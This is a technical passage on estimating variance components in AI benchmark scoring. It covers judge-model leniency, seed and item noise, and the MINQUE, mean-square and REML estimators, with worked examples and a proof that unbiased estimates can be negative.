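| Seeds within items | Averages of the ten conversations on one item | σ²(E) + J σ²(S) | 2.82 |
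| Residual | What is left after removing conversation and judge averages | σ²(E) | 1.49 |

Each line contains everything in the line below it plus one new component, so the evaluator can solve for the components from the bottom up. For Qwen, the residual variance is 1.49, the seed variance is (2.82 − 1.49)/5, or 0.27, and the item variance is (79.3 − 2.82)/50, or 1.53. The same kind of subtraction removed leftover seed noise from item averages in the two-component case.

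To estimate the variance between judges, *CyclicJudge* averages the squared deviations of the five judges' mean scores from the overall mean, then subtracts a correction for the noise in those means. The correction is only 0.0015 for Qwen because each judge scored 800 conversations.

| Component | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 |
| Seeds | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 |
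| Judges | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 |
| Judges' share of one score's variance | 22% | 18% | 21% |
| Judges' share of the benchmark score's variance, with one judge and one seed | 96% | 95% | 96% |

(The residual includes the item-by-judge interaction, which *CyclicJudge* doesn't model separately and which pushes its seed estimates down.)

The last two rows describe the same judges. Their share of the variance rises from about a fifth to nearly all of it because averaging over 80 items doesn't shrink the variance they contribute. For Qwen, this means a standard error of about 1 point on the ten-point scale. If the evaluator only cares about the verdict of the one judge used, the standard error is about 0.2.

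### Whether graders are random or fixed

Whether to treat graders as fixed or random should depend on whether the score is meant to hold for other graders. *CyclicJudge* treats its judges as fixed because a model's leniency is a lasting property. This is a weak reason, since an item's difficulty is also lasting, and evaluators still treat items as random when they want to generalize to other items.

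In *CyclicJudge* the score is meant to be the average verdict of the five judges. Chance only comes in if the evaluator uses some of them, picked at random. With J judges drawn from a pool of M, the variance of their average leniency is

σ²(G)/J × (M − J)/(M − 1)

The last factor is 1 with one judge out of five, and 0 with all five because the evaluator has then measured the target itself. If the judges are a sample from a much larger population, the factor disappears and the variance is σ²(G)/J, even when all five take part. The estimate of σ²(G) also rises slightly, because estimating the variance of the larger population means dividing by four instead of five. With all 4,000 scores for Qwen, the standard error is 0.14 points if the five judges are the whole population and 0.51 if they are a sample.

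These five judges are hard to regard as a random sample, since three of them are also among the models being scored. With so few judges, any estimate of how much judges in general differ is also very rough. Both problems favor treating the panel as fixed and naming it next to the score. But a fixed panel is only useful if it stays the same, and hosted models often change.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider as graders of student essays. The two models in every pair differed in severity by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays an average of 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Another judge became unavailable halfway through the study, when its provider restricted access to older models. Evaluators who expect to replace their judge within a year therefore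 have a practical reason to count judge variance as error, even if they chose today's judge deliberately.

If the panel really is fixed, the evaluator can remove its internal differences without having every judge score every answer. The round-robin that gives *CyclicJudge* its name assigns the first conversation to the first judge, the second to the second, and so on. Suppose the evaluator can pay for B judge calls per item, where B is a multiple of the J judges in the panel. Leaving aside the item variance, which is the same in each case, the variance of the benchmark score is:

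| How the evaluator spends B calls per item | Variance |
|---|---|
| All J judges score each of B/J answers | (J σ²(S) + σ²(E)) / (NB) |
| A random judge scores each of B answers | (σ²(S) + σ²(G) + σ²(E)) / (NB) |
| Judges take turns over B answers | (σ²(S) + σ²(E)) / (NB) |

Rotating the judges is never worse than the other two designs, because every judge's leniency counts equally and the evaluator still gets B different answers. In the MT-Bench data, rotation reduced this part of the variance by about 30 to 35% compared with random assignment, at five calls per item. The table counts only judge calls, but new answers also cost money. Rotation doesn't make the panel more representative, so if the five judges are a sample, σ²(G)/5 remains.

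Another option for a fixed judge is to measure its leniency and subtract it. Sunkavalli did this with 100 essays that already had human scores. On other essays, the judge's typical error against human scores fell from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained, because a constant correction can't fix disagreements about particular essays.

### Two more studies of graders

Sunkavalli's preregistered audit, dated August 2026, is a useful check on the MT-Bench result because it has more judges and repeats the grading. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Students wrote the essays, so there are no seeds in the sense used here, and the repeats measure only the judges' own noise. The variance components also come from mean squares.

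| Component | Variance | Share of one score's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay within topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge by topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeat noise | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Judge differences account for 16.7% of the variance, close to the 18 to 22% on MT-Bench. If one judge scored all 977 essays once, judge differences would make up about 96% of the variance of the average score, which also agrees with *CyclicJudge*.

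The most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human reference, and the most severe scored 189 points below it. Trained human graders seem to differ far less. On a second set of essays, in English, two trained raters differed by about 1% of the score range on average, while the judges were spread over 15 to 33% of it. Comparing a spread over 11 judges with a gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large. Evaluators who choose a judge by its correlation with human scores won't notice these differences in severity, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. On the Portuguese essays, all twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

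Repeat noise was the smallest problem, and some of it came from the evaluator's choice of temperature. Setting the temperature to zero removed 38% to 100% of it, depending on the judge, but changed each judge's average severity by at most 9 points. Asking the same judge again therefore makes a score more stable but doesn't bring it closer to another judge's score.

The pattern is different in Messing's study of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges classified 141 responses as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the judge's instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the mean, and the item-by-judge interaction made up 16.7%.

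These shares are for an average over three judges. With one judge, both terms would triple, and if everything else stayed the same, the judge main effect would make up nearly 60%, still well below the 95% on MT-Bench. Most of the responses were clearly safe and the judges disagreed mainly about a few borderline ones, so they differed little in overall leniency. The April version of the paper divided up the variance of a single score, and the interaction was the largest part, at 43.9%. Combining the figures from the two versions, the judge main effect was less than 1% of that variance. It overtook the interaction in the mean because averaging divides the interaction by the number of items as well as the number of judges, but divides the main effect only by the number of judges.

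(The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. With about 94% of responses rated safe, the April version's share of 44% rose to 87% when the model worked with log-odds, which stretch small differences between probabilities near 100%.)

An evaluator can use the interaction to find doubtful items that a person should check. In another of Messing's tests, nine people and three model judges decided which country each of 50 responses about state institutions favored. The models agreed with the human majority less often on responses whose ratings varied more across prompts, judges and temperatures (a correlation of −0.68).

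More precise instructions don't necessarily make judges agree. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different providers score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, and 33.4% came from general differences between models. The remaining 32.2% was specific to particular combinations of model and transcript. The share the models agreed on was 74% for sentiment, but only 4% for a measure that gave them an explicit rule for counting specific words.

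### Scores and rankings

A judge that is equally strict with all models affects the level of their scores but not their ranking. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that averaging over seven models made the ranking of transcripts reliable, by a conventional standard, for ten of the 13 measures, but the level of the scores reliable for only five.

However, a single MT-Bench judge's leniency could differ by up to about 1.7 points from one tested model to another. As a judge, Qwen gave itself the top score, 8.02, and GPT-5.2 7.91, while GPT-5.2 gave itself 8.67 and Qwen 6.10. *CyclicJudge* estimates the components separately for each tested model, so σ²(G) in each column includes this interaction between model and judge. Some of the 95% would cancel out in a comparison between two models, but the part that favors one of them would not.

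The target also matters for Messing's Chatbot Arena result, in which intervals from one judge and one prompt had 78% coverage at 2,000 matches. Three judges had scored 4,676 matches under five prompt variants, and the "true" value was the average over all 15 combinations, 0.389. The usual interval would have been fine if the evaluator had wanted the average verdict of one judge under one prompt. Intervals that included judge and prompt variance had at least 95% coverage, but they don't quite fit the target either, because they also allow for new judges and prompts. For the fixed panel, Messing recommends keeping all 15 combinations and resampling only the matches. The 78% coverage shows that one judge and one prompt are a poor substitute for the panel, but it doesn't measure how well either interval would perform with new judges.

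Averaging over the panel also raised agreement with the human votes on the matches, from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked a winner directly.

Developers can also exploit judge and prompt variance. A developer who submits many versions of a model and publishes the best result gains, on average, the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of that many standardized random draws. Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch. Messing projects that with 27 versions and the number of votes a new model typically has at launch, the gain would be 41 points on the Elo scale (the rating system used in chess) if one judge and one prompt replaced the human voters. The gain would be 7 points with three judges and five prompts, and 10 with human voters. Collecting more votes reduces the noise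 from people and matches but doesn't reduce the noise from relying on a single judge and prompt.

### Which estimators evaluators use

Most of these studies estimate their variance components from mean squares. *CyclicJudge*, Sunkavalli and the rubric-phrasing simulations in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* all do so, and the estimator in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* equals the mean-square one when the table is complete. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has the most elaborate design, which crosses people, models, templates, formats and views and yields 31 mean squares. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) applies the method to 14,400 automated essay scores. Both papers report negative estimates as zero.

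Messing uses the R package lme4 to estimate variance components by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the values that make the observed differences between scores most probable. *Machine individuality* (2026) also uses lme4, to separate a model's general bias in rating words from its idiosyncratic reactions to particular words and from noise across repeats. *Brittlebench* applies the law of total variance directly instead of fitting a mixed model.

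Nobody seems to have used MINQUE in an AI evaluation yet, probably because AI evaluators can usually fill every cell of their tables, as Sunkavalli did with more than 35,000 essay scores. In a complete table, it is easy to calculate the mean squares and solve for the variance components, and REML gives the same estimates as long as none is negative. One of the nearest examples of MINQUE in use is *A Kernel-Based Neural Network for High-dimensional Genetic Risk Prediction Analysis* (2021), which uses it to predict disease risk from genes.

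## How MINQUE estimates variance components

If some runs crash or graders see only some of the answers, there can be several reasonable sets of mean squares, and they give different estimates. MINQUE uses the same procedure for complete and incomplete tables. In a complete table, its estimates equal the mean-square estimates, which are the easiest introduction to the method.

### From mean squares to quadratic forms

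Suppose an evaluator poses two items under two prompt variants and gives each cell one score out of 100:

| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 80 | 70 |
| Item 2 | 60 | 54 |

The prompt mean square is N (the number of items) times the sample variance of the variants' averages. Its expected value is σ²(R) + Nσ²(P). The residual mean square, which measures what is left after subtracting item and variant averages, has an expected value of σ²(R). Therefore

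estimated prompt variance = (prompt mean square − residual mean square) / N

The variants average 70 and 62, which have a sample variance of 32. Each average covers two scores, so the prompt mean square is 2 × 32 = 64. The four residuals are all 1 point up or down, so their squares sum to 4, and with one degree of freedom their mean square is also 4. The estimated prompt variance is (64 − 4)/2 = 30, so a typical variant shifts scores by about 5.5 points.

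With two items and two variants, a quicker way to get the same number is to take half the product of the two items' score changes. Item 1 lost 10 points when the variant changed and item 2 lost 6, and half of 10 × 6 is 30. Both changes include the same prompt effect. Each also includes chance variation and an effect of the wording specific to that item, but these add nothing to the product on average. In a larger table, the mean-square estimate is the average of such half-products over all pairs of items and all pairs of variants.

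A weighted sum of squares and products of scores is a *quadratic form*. Put all the scores in a column y and the weights in a square table A, with one row and one column for each score. The quadratic form y'Ay multiplies every pair of scores together, multiplies the result by the pair's weight, and adds everything up. For the prompt variance above, the weights are:

| | Item 1, variant 1 | Item 1, variant 2 | Item 2, variant 1 | Item 2, variant 2 |
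|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1, variant 1 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| Item 1, variant 2 | 0 | 0 | −¼ | ¼ |
| Item 2, variant 1 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 | 0 |
| Item 2, variant 2 | −¼ | ¼ | 0 | 0 |

All mean squares are quadratic forms, and so are the estimates that evaluators calculate from them.

The expected value of a quadratic form depends only on the mean of the scores and on which scores share a source. For each source i, let Vᵢ be a table with a 1 wherever two scores share a level of that source and a 0 everywhere else. (With a subscript, V is a table. Without one, it is still the number of prompt variants.) If all scores have the mean μ and there are m components σ₁², …, σₘ², then

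E(y'Ay) = μ² × (sum of all the weights in A) + σ₁² tr(AV₁) + … + σₘ² tr(AVₘ)

The *trace* of a table, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. tr(AVᵢ) equals the sum of A's weights for pairs of scores that share a level of source i, including each score's pair with itself.

In the example, the weights add up to zero, so the mean drops out. Pairs that share a prompt variant have a total weight of 1, and pairs that share an item have a total weight of 0. The diagonal is also 0, which removes the remainder. The expected value is therefore σ²(P), whatever the other components are.

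### Rao's derivation

In an incomplete table, many different sets of weights pass these checks. Rao's papers provide a way to choose one. As Chaubey and Mondal (2008), in *Estimation of distinct elements of a covariance matrix*, recount, Rao started in 1970 with regressions whose errors have unequal variances, and then extended the method to variance components. Rao (1971), in *Estimation of variance and covariance components*, solves the minimization problem behind it. Rao (1972), in *Estimation of variance and covariance components in linear models*, writes the model as

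y = Xβ + Uξ

where ξ is a list of all the random effects (every item effect, every prompt effect, and so on) and U records which of them enter each score. Xβ is the fixed part. If the only fixed quantity is the overall mean, X is a column of ones and β is μ.

Suppose the evaluator wants to estimate a combination p₁σ₁² + … + pₘσₘ². To estimate the prompt variance alone, the evaluator sets the p for that component to 1 and the others to 0. Rao puts two conditions on the weights.

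- AX = 0. Changing the fixed part, for example by adding ten points to every score, then leaves the estimate unchanged.
- tr(AVᵢ) = pᵢ for every source i. This makes the estimate unbiased.

To choose among the tables that satisfy both, Rao asks what an evaluator would do if the random effects were visible. With five known prompt effects, the natural estimate of their variance is the average of their five squares. This is also a quadratic form, ξ'Δξ, where Δ is a diagonal table with pᵢ divided by the number of levels of source i in the place of each effect from that source. Because AX = 0, the real estimate y'Ay equals ξ'U'AUξ. The two therefore differ by

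ξ'(U'AU − Δ)ξ

Nobody can observe ξ, so Rao minimizes the Euclidean norm of the table in the middle (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which gives the method the "minimum norm" in its name. If we multiply out the squared norm, the unbiasedness condition fixes every term except tr(AVAV), where V = V₁ + … + Vₘ. Minimizing the norm therefore means minimizing that trace.

This version treats all the components as if they were equally large. An evaluator who expects their sizes to differ can use guesses at their relative sizes as *prior weights* w₁, …, wₘ and minimize tr(AWAW) instead, where W = w₁V₁ + … + wₘVₘ. Only the ratios of the weights affect the estimates.

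The solution, which Chaubey and Mondal state as a theorem, is a weighted sum of the tables RV₁R, …, RVₘR. Inserting it into the unbiasedness conditions gives one set of linear equations that serves for every choice of p:

S s = q

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The column of estimated variance components |
| W | The covariance matrix that the scores would have if the prior weights were the true components |
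| R | W⁻¹ − W⁻¹X(X'W⁻¹X)⁻¹X'W⁻¹, which removes the fixed part and gives less weight to scores that W treats as repeating each other |
| Sᵢⱼ | tr(RVᵢRVⱼ), the entry of S in row i and column j |
| qᵢ | y'RVᵢRy, a quadratic form that is large when scores sharing a level of source i deviate in the same direction |

MINQUE works like the mean-square method, but with the quadratic forms qᵢ in place of the mean squares. It sets each qᵢ equal to its expected value, Sᵢ₁σ₁² + … + Sᵢₘσₘ², and solves for the components. This expression for the expected value is correct for any W, so bad prior weights can make the estimates noisier but cannot bias them.

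### A worked example with three items

A model has answered one item four times and two other items twice each. It scored 1, 1, 1, 0 on the first item, 1, 0 on the second and 0, 0 on the third. The evaluator wants to estimate the item variance, a, and the seed variance, e.

The simplest prior weights are 0 for items and 1 for seeds. W is then the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and R only subtracts the overall mean, 0.5. Every deviation is therefore +0.5 or −0.5.

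The deviations within each item add up to +1, 0 and −1, and q₁ is the sum of the squares of these totals, which is 2. The sum of the squares of the eight individual deviations is q₂, which is also 2.

S depends only on how many answers each item has. Make a table with a row and a column for each item. On the diagonal, put the item's number of answers minus its square divided by 8, the total number of answers. Elsewhere, put minus the product of the two items' numbers divided by 8:

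| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Item 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Item 3 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

S₁₁ is the sum of the nine squared entries, 13. S₁₂ is the sum of the diagonal, 5. S₂₂ is the number of answers minus one, 7. The equations are

13a + 5e = 2

5a + 7e = 2

and the solution is a = 4/66 = 0.061 and e = 16/66 = 0.242.

Pukelsheim (1981), in *Linear Models and Convex Geometry*, points out that MINQUE corresponds to least squares applied to tables instead of columns of data. In this example, multiplying each of the eight deviations by itself and by each of the others gives a table of 64 products. The expected value of each product is a known multiple of a plus a known multiple of e. Fitting a and e to the 64 products by ordinary least squares gives the same two equations.

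The mean-square method gives slightly different results. The squared deviations from each item's own average add up to 0.75 for the first item, 0.5 for the second and 0 for the third. Dividing the total of 1.25 by its 5 degrees of freedom gives a seed variance of 0.250. The mean square between items is 0.75/2, or 0.375, and its expected value is e + 2.5a. The 2.5 is an adjusted average number of answers per item, slightly below the ordinary average of 2.67 because the number of answers varies between items. Substituting 0.250 for e gives an item variance of (0.375 − 0.250)/2.5, or 0.050.

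The seed estimates differ because the mean-square method estimates seed noise only from disagreement within an item, while MINQUE also uses differences between item averages. Under the prior weights above, items are not expected to differ, so those differences would also be seed noise. The item estimates differ mainly because the two methods weight items differently. q₁ weights an item's squared deviation from the overall mean in proportion to the square of its number of answers, which is 16 for the first item and 4 for the others. Between-item mean squares weight it by the number of answers, 4 and 2.

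### What the prior weights change

Here are the estimates from the same eight answers under several choices:

| Method | Item variance | Seed variance |
|---|---|---|
| MINQUE, items 0 and seeds 1 | 0.061 | 0.242 |
| MINQUE, items 1 and seeds 1 | 0.047 | 0.249 |
| MINQUE, item weight far larger than seed weight | 0.042 | 0.250 |
| Mean squares | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| REML | 0.054 | 0.247 |

The first two rows are the defaults in SAS and SPSS, respectively. IBM's *METHOD Subcommand (VARCOMP command)*, part of the SPSS manual, calls them MINQUE(0) and MINQUE(1), while SAS's *The VARCOMP Procedure* calls the first MIVQUE0. The two defaults give item variances that differ by almost 30%, so anyone who publishes a MINQUE estimate should state the weights.

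Two extreme cases explain the third row. If items differ greatly and seeds hardly at all, each item's average is almost exact no matter how many answers it comes from, so all items should count equally. If items don't differ, an average over many answers is much more informative than an average over two, and should count for more.

Weights close to the truth make the estimate less variable. For normally distributed scores with the same numbers of answers (4, 2 and 2) and a true seed variance of 1, the variance of the item estimate would be:

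| True item variance | MINQUE, items 0 and seeds 1 | MINQUE, items 1 and seeds 1 | Mean squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2.27 | 2.05 | 2.06 |

The wrong weights make the estimate about 10% less precise, whichever way they are wrong. That matters far less than the uncertainty from having only three items. When the true item variance is 1, its estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.4 even with the right weights.

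Weights matter more when the numbers of answers are very unequal. Suppose an evaluator ran one item 50 times while debugging and the others twice each. With no prior weight on items, that item's squared deviation counts 625 times as much in q₁ as any other item's. If items really differ, the estimate then depends mostly on whether that item is unusual.

Earlier studies are a reasonable source of weights. For the score of a single model, the median in Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode data suggests weights of about 3 for items to 1 for seeds. For the difference between two training runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, Wang's figures suggest 1 to 36, which puts almost no weight on items. An evaluator could also use the estimates from a first round of MINQUE as weights for a second. Chaubey and Mondal did this with a blood measurement from the sons of 14 families, with one to five sons per family. Families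 correspond to items and sons to seeds. The estimated component shared within families fell from 0.0293 to 0.0279, and the estimated total variance barely changed. But weights taken from the same data depend on the scores, so the proof of unbiasedness no longer applies to the second round.

### Right-or-wrong scores

The derivation so far does not assume that the scores are normally distributed. The expected value of a quadratic form depends only on means, variances and covariances, so MINQUE is unbiased for any score distribution whose covariances follow the model.

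Scores of 0 and 1 have the covariance structure that MINQUE assumes. By the law of total variance, their variance is the sum of item variance and seed variance. The covariance between two answers to the same item equals the item variance, and answers to different items have zero covariance. Some items can have much more seed noise than others, because the seed variance component is an average over randomly drawn items. The procedure that produced the estimates of 0.061 and 0.242 is therefore unbiased, even though the eight scores are not normally distributed.

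The estimates are unbiased only if the number of answers per item does not depend on the answers themselves. Suppose an evaluator reruns only the items that the model got wrong the first time, and every item has a success probability of 0.6. Every item with two answers then starts with a failure, and 60% of them end with a success. The mean-square estimate of seed variance will be about 0.30 instead of the true 0.24. Crashes can cause a similar bias. If an agent solves a task half the time, but half of its failed runs crash and leave no score, the recorded success rate is two thirds. Counting crashes as failures avoids the problem if the benchmark defines success that way.

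MINQUE estimates may not have minimum variance if the scores are not normally distributed. For normal data, the variance of a quadratic form that satisfies AX = 0 is 2 tr(AVAV), where V is the true covariance matrix of the scores. Minimizing tr(AWAW) therefore minimizes the variance of the estimate if the prior weights are right. For other distributions, the variance also depends on the kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur.

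The normal formula for the variance of an estimate can be far off for pass/fail scores. Gao and Owen (2016) show in *Efficient moment calculations for variance components in large unbalanced crossed random effects* that in large data sets the variance of the residual estimate is approximately σ⁴(κ + 2)/n, where σ² is the residual variance, n is the number of scores and κ is the excess kurtosis. The normal formula sets κ to 0. Suppose every item on a benchmark has the same success probability, so that all the variance is seed noise. At 98% accuracy, κ is about 45, and the normal formula gives a standard deviation almost five times too small. At 50% accuracy, κ is −2 and the leading term disappears, so the normal formula gives a variance that is far too large.

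Right-or-wrong scores also break the assumption that the effects are independent. An item's success probability determines how much its score varies across seeds, so the item effect and the seed noise are uncorrelated but not independent. Resampling whole items is probably a better way to get an error bar for a variance component of such scores than either formula, at least when there are enough items.

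Complete tables are an exception. If every item has the same number of answers and nothing distinguishes one item from another in advance, averaging a quadratic estimator over all relabelings of the items does not increase its variance. Averaging any unbiased quadratic estimator this way gives the mean-square estimator, which therefore has the smallest variance of them all, whatever the distribution. The argument also works for items crossed with prompts.

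### MIVQUE, mean squares and REML

*MIVQUE* (minimum variance quadratic unbiased estimation) starts from a different goal than MINQUE does, minimizing the variance of the estimates at guessed values of the components. Harville (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood Approaches to Variance Component Estimation and to Related Problems*, shows that MIVQUE for normal data leads to the same equations as MINQUE with the Euclidean norm. This explains why SAS and IBM use different names for essentially one method.

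In a complete table, the prior weights cancel and MINQUE gives the mean-square estimates. When every item has the same number of seeds, MINQUE separates item variance from seed variance with the same subtraction as Wang, but divides by N − 1 where Wang divides by N.

For incomplete tables, *An overview of variance component estimation* (1995) concludes that mean-square estimators have no optimal property apart from being unbiased. They may not be uniquely defined either. If some cells of an item-by-prompt table are empty, an analyst can calculate the sum of squares for items first and then the additional sum of squares for prompts, or the reverse, and the two orders usually give different estimates. Harville also reports that, for most incomplete designs with a single random factor, some other quadratic unbiased estimator has a smaller variance than a standard mean-square method at every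 possible value of the components. No quadratic unbiased estimator has a smaller variance than a MIVQUE at every possible value.

At REML's solution, the same quadratic forms equal their expected values, but the weights in W are the estimated components. An analyst can therefore reach it by repeating MINQUE, each time using the last estimates as the new prior weights. In the three-item example, if the first round puts no weight on items, the estimated item variance goes from 0.061 to 0.053 to 0.054 and stays there. Harville adds that the results match only if the estimates converge to a maximum of the likelihood and no component reaches REML's lower limit of zero.

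REML's derivation assumes normality, but MINQUE leads to the same equations without that assumption. Harville takes this as a sign that REML estimates are reasonable for other distributions too. TIBCO's *Estimation of Variance Components*, from the manual for the program Statistica, describes a practical use of the connection, in which MIVQUE(0) estimates are the starting values for REML.

### When an evaluation needs MINQUE

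MINQUE is useful when seed counts differ, cells are missing for reasons unrelated to the scores, or each grader sees only some of the answers. It offers no benefit when the table is complete.

Partial grading is probably the most common of these, because human graders are expensive. Suppose one grader scores each of 1,000 answers, and a second grader also scores a random 100 of them. This adds 10% to the grading cost and gives the evaluator 100 pairs of grades that help separate seed noise from grader noise. No standard table of mean squares fits this design. To set up the MINQUE equations, the evaluator only has to record which grades share an item, which share an answer and which share a grader. The same is true when judges take turns, as in *CyclicJudge*.

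As described earlier, seed noise and grader noise merge if every answer gets only one grade, and MINQUE cannot separate them. The tables Vᵢ for seeds and for the remainder are then identical, so S has two identical rows and the equations have no unique solution.

REML also handles all of these designs, and free software for it is widely available. It is usually the better choice for a single analysis of a moderately large evaluation because it doesn't depend on guessed weights. MINQUE is better when unbiasedness matters more than precision. For example, when an evaluator averages variance components over 50 models, each with little data, MINQUE's errors tend to cancel if the weights are fixed in advance and the average includes any negative estimates. MINQUE also needs no iteration, so it can't fail to converge, and an analyst can specify the whole calculation before seeing any scores.

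### What it costs to compute

Solving the equations as written requires inverting W, which has a row and a column for every score. For the more than 35,000 essay scores that Sunkavalli collected, W would have over 1.2 billion entries and take up about 10 gigabytes.

If seeds are nested in items and there are no other sources of variance, W splits into one small block per item, and a short formula gives the inverse of each block. When items are crossed with prompts or graders, W doesn't split, but software can work with a matrix that has one row per level instead of one per score. According to Gao and Owen, likelihood methods then take time that grows with the cube of the number of levels and memory that grows with its square. Most benchmarks are small enough for this. One with 2,000 items and 5 prompt variants has 2,005 levels, which a laptop can handle in seconds.

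Putting all the prior weight on the residual makes W the identity, which avoids the inversion. For each source, the program totals the deviations at each level, squares the totals and adds the squares, as in the three-item example. It computes S by counting how often levels occur together. SAS says it made this version the default because it is fast.

Logs of user ratings can be so large that only such shortcuts are practical. The Netflix data have about 100 million ratings and 498,000 levels (480,189 customers and 17,770 films). A matrix with one row and one column per level would occupy about 2 terabytes. Gao and Owen also found that standard Bayesian simulation methods scale badly. The most common, the Gibbs sampler, takes time proportional to at least n^1.5 on n crossed observations, because the number of steps it needs grows with the table.

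They therefore return to the method of moments and choose three quadratic forms that a program can calculate in one pass through the data. Suppose n scores are arranged in a table with N items as rows and V prompt variants as columns. Each cell holds at most one score, and many cells may be empty. Let nᵢ be the number of scores for item i and nᵥ the number for variant v.

| Quadratic form | Expected value |
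|---|---|
| Squared deviations from each item's average, added up | (n − N)(σ²(P) + σ²(R)) |
| Squared deviations from each variant's average, added up | (n − V)(σ²(I) + σ²(R)) |
| n times the squared deviations from the overall average, added up | (n² − Σnᵢ²)σ²(I) + (n² − Σnᵥ²)σ²(P) + (n² − n)σ²(R) |

Scores for the same item share its item effect, so σ²(I) drops out of the first line. Similarly, σ²(P) drops out of the second because scores for the same prompt variant share its prompt effect. Setting the three forms equal to their expected values gives three equations for three components. In the example of two items and two variants, the forms are 68, 328 and 1,568. The solution is 160 for items, 30 for prompts and 4 for the remainder, which matches the estimates from the mean squares.

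The running time grows in proportion to n, and the program stores only a few numbers per item and per variant. The estimates are unbiased without any assumption of normality. Fixing the quadratic forms in advance removes the need to choose prior weights, but it also means that the estimates generally don't have the smallest possible variance. In simulations with normal data, though, Gao and Owen found that the method performed competitively with maximum likelihood.

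A second pass gives a standard error for each component, using estimates of the kurtosis. The exact variances would take longer than linear time, so Gao and Owen replace the slow terms with upper bounds, which makes the standard errors somewhat too large on purpose. Their simplest approximation for the item component is

Var(estimated σ²(I)) ≈ σ⁴(I) × (κ + 2) × Σnᵢ²/n²

where κ is now the excess kurtosis of the item effects. If all items have the same number of scores, the last factor is 1/N. The precision of the item variance then depends on the number of items and hardly at all on the number of scores. The corresponding formula for prompts has the factor Σnᵥ²/n², but it applies only when no single variant accounts for much of the data. With five prompt variants, each has about a fifth of the scores, and the approximation is unreliable. The three equations still give an unbiased estimate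 of the prompt variance, but it rests on five draws, whether the log contains a thousand scores or a hundred million.

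## Why an unbiased estimate can be negative

In the three-item example, the model scored 1, 1, 1, 0 on the first item, 1, 0 on the second and 0, 0 on the third, and the MINQUE estimate of the item variance was 0.061. If the model had instead got the third item right on its second try, scoring 0, 1, the estimate would have been −0.102.

The first of the two MINQUE equations was 13a + 5e = q₁, where a is the item variance, e is the seed variance, and q₁ is the sum of the squares of the items' total deviations. Solving it for the item variance gives

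a = (q₁ − 5e)/13

The 5e is what seed noise alone would add to q₁ on average, and subtracting it is what makes the estimate negative.

| | Third item 0, 0 | Third item 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates on the three items | 0.75, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 |
| q₁ | 2 | 0.375 |
| Estimated seed variance, e | 0.242 | 0.341 |
| Amount to subtract, 5e | 1.21 | 1.70 |
| Estimated item variance, a | 0.061 | −0.102 |

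The new answer brings the third item's success rate closer to the others, so q₁ falls. It also makes the third item's two answers differ, so the estimated seed variance rises. The items' success rates now differ less than they usually would from seed noise alone. The mean-square method also subtracts seed noise, and it gives −0.115 for the same eight answers.

Suppose the model has an even chance of getting each answer right. The true item variance is then zero, and all 256 possible patterns of eight right or wrong answers are equally likely. The MINQUE estimate is negative for 144 of them, positive for 110, and zero for the two in which all the answers are the same. The 256 estimates average exactly zero, which matches the true variance. If the evaluator replaced the negative estimates with zero, the average would be 0.045.

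### Why no quadratic form avoids it

Choosing different weights can't rule out negative estimates. In a model with item variance and seed variance, a quadratic form y'Ay is an unbiased estimate of the item variance only if the weights in A add up to 0, tr(AV₁) is 1, and tr(A) is 0, where V₁ marks which scores share an item.

Suppose that the form is never negative. If one score is 1 and the others are 0, the form equals that score's diagonal weight, so no diagonal weight is negative. But the diagonal weights add up to tr(A), which is 0, so they are all 0. If two scores are 1 and the others are 0, the form then equals twice the weight for that pair, so no off-diagonal weight is negative. Since all the weights add up to 0, they must all be 0. That makes tr(AV₁) equal to 0 instead of 1, so no such form exists.

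In matrix terms, a positive semidefinite matrix with a trace of zero is the zero matrix. The argument above needs only scores of 0 and 1, so it covers right-or-wrong benchmarks as well as continuous scores. It also covers prompt and grader variance, because any unbiased estimate of either must cancel the residual variance, which again requires tr(A) = 0.

*Nonnegative Minimum Biased Estimation in Variance Component Models* (Lee, 1989) restates L. R. LaMotte's 1973 result that the residual variance is the only component in the standard analysis-of-variance models that can have an unbiased quadratic estimator that is never negative. According to Lee, Rao had suggested a year earlier looking for a MINQUE among the forms that are never negative, but warned that finding one, if it existed, would probably be hard.

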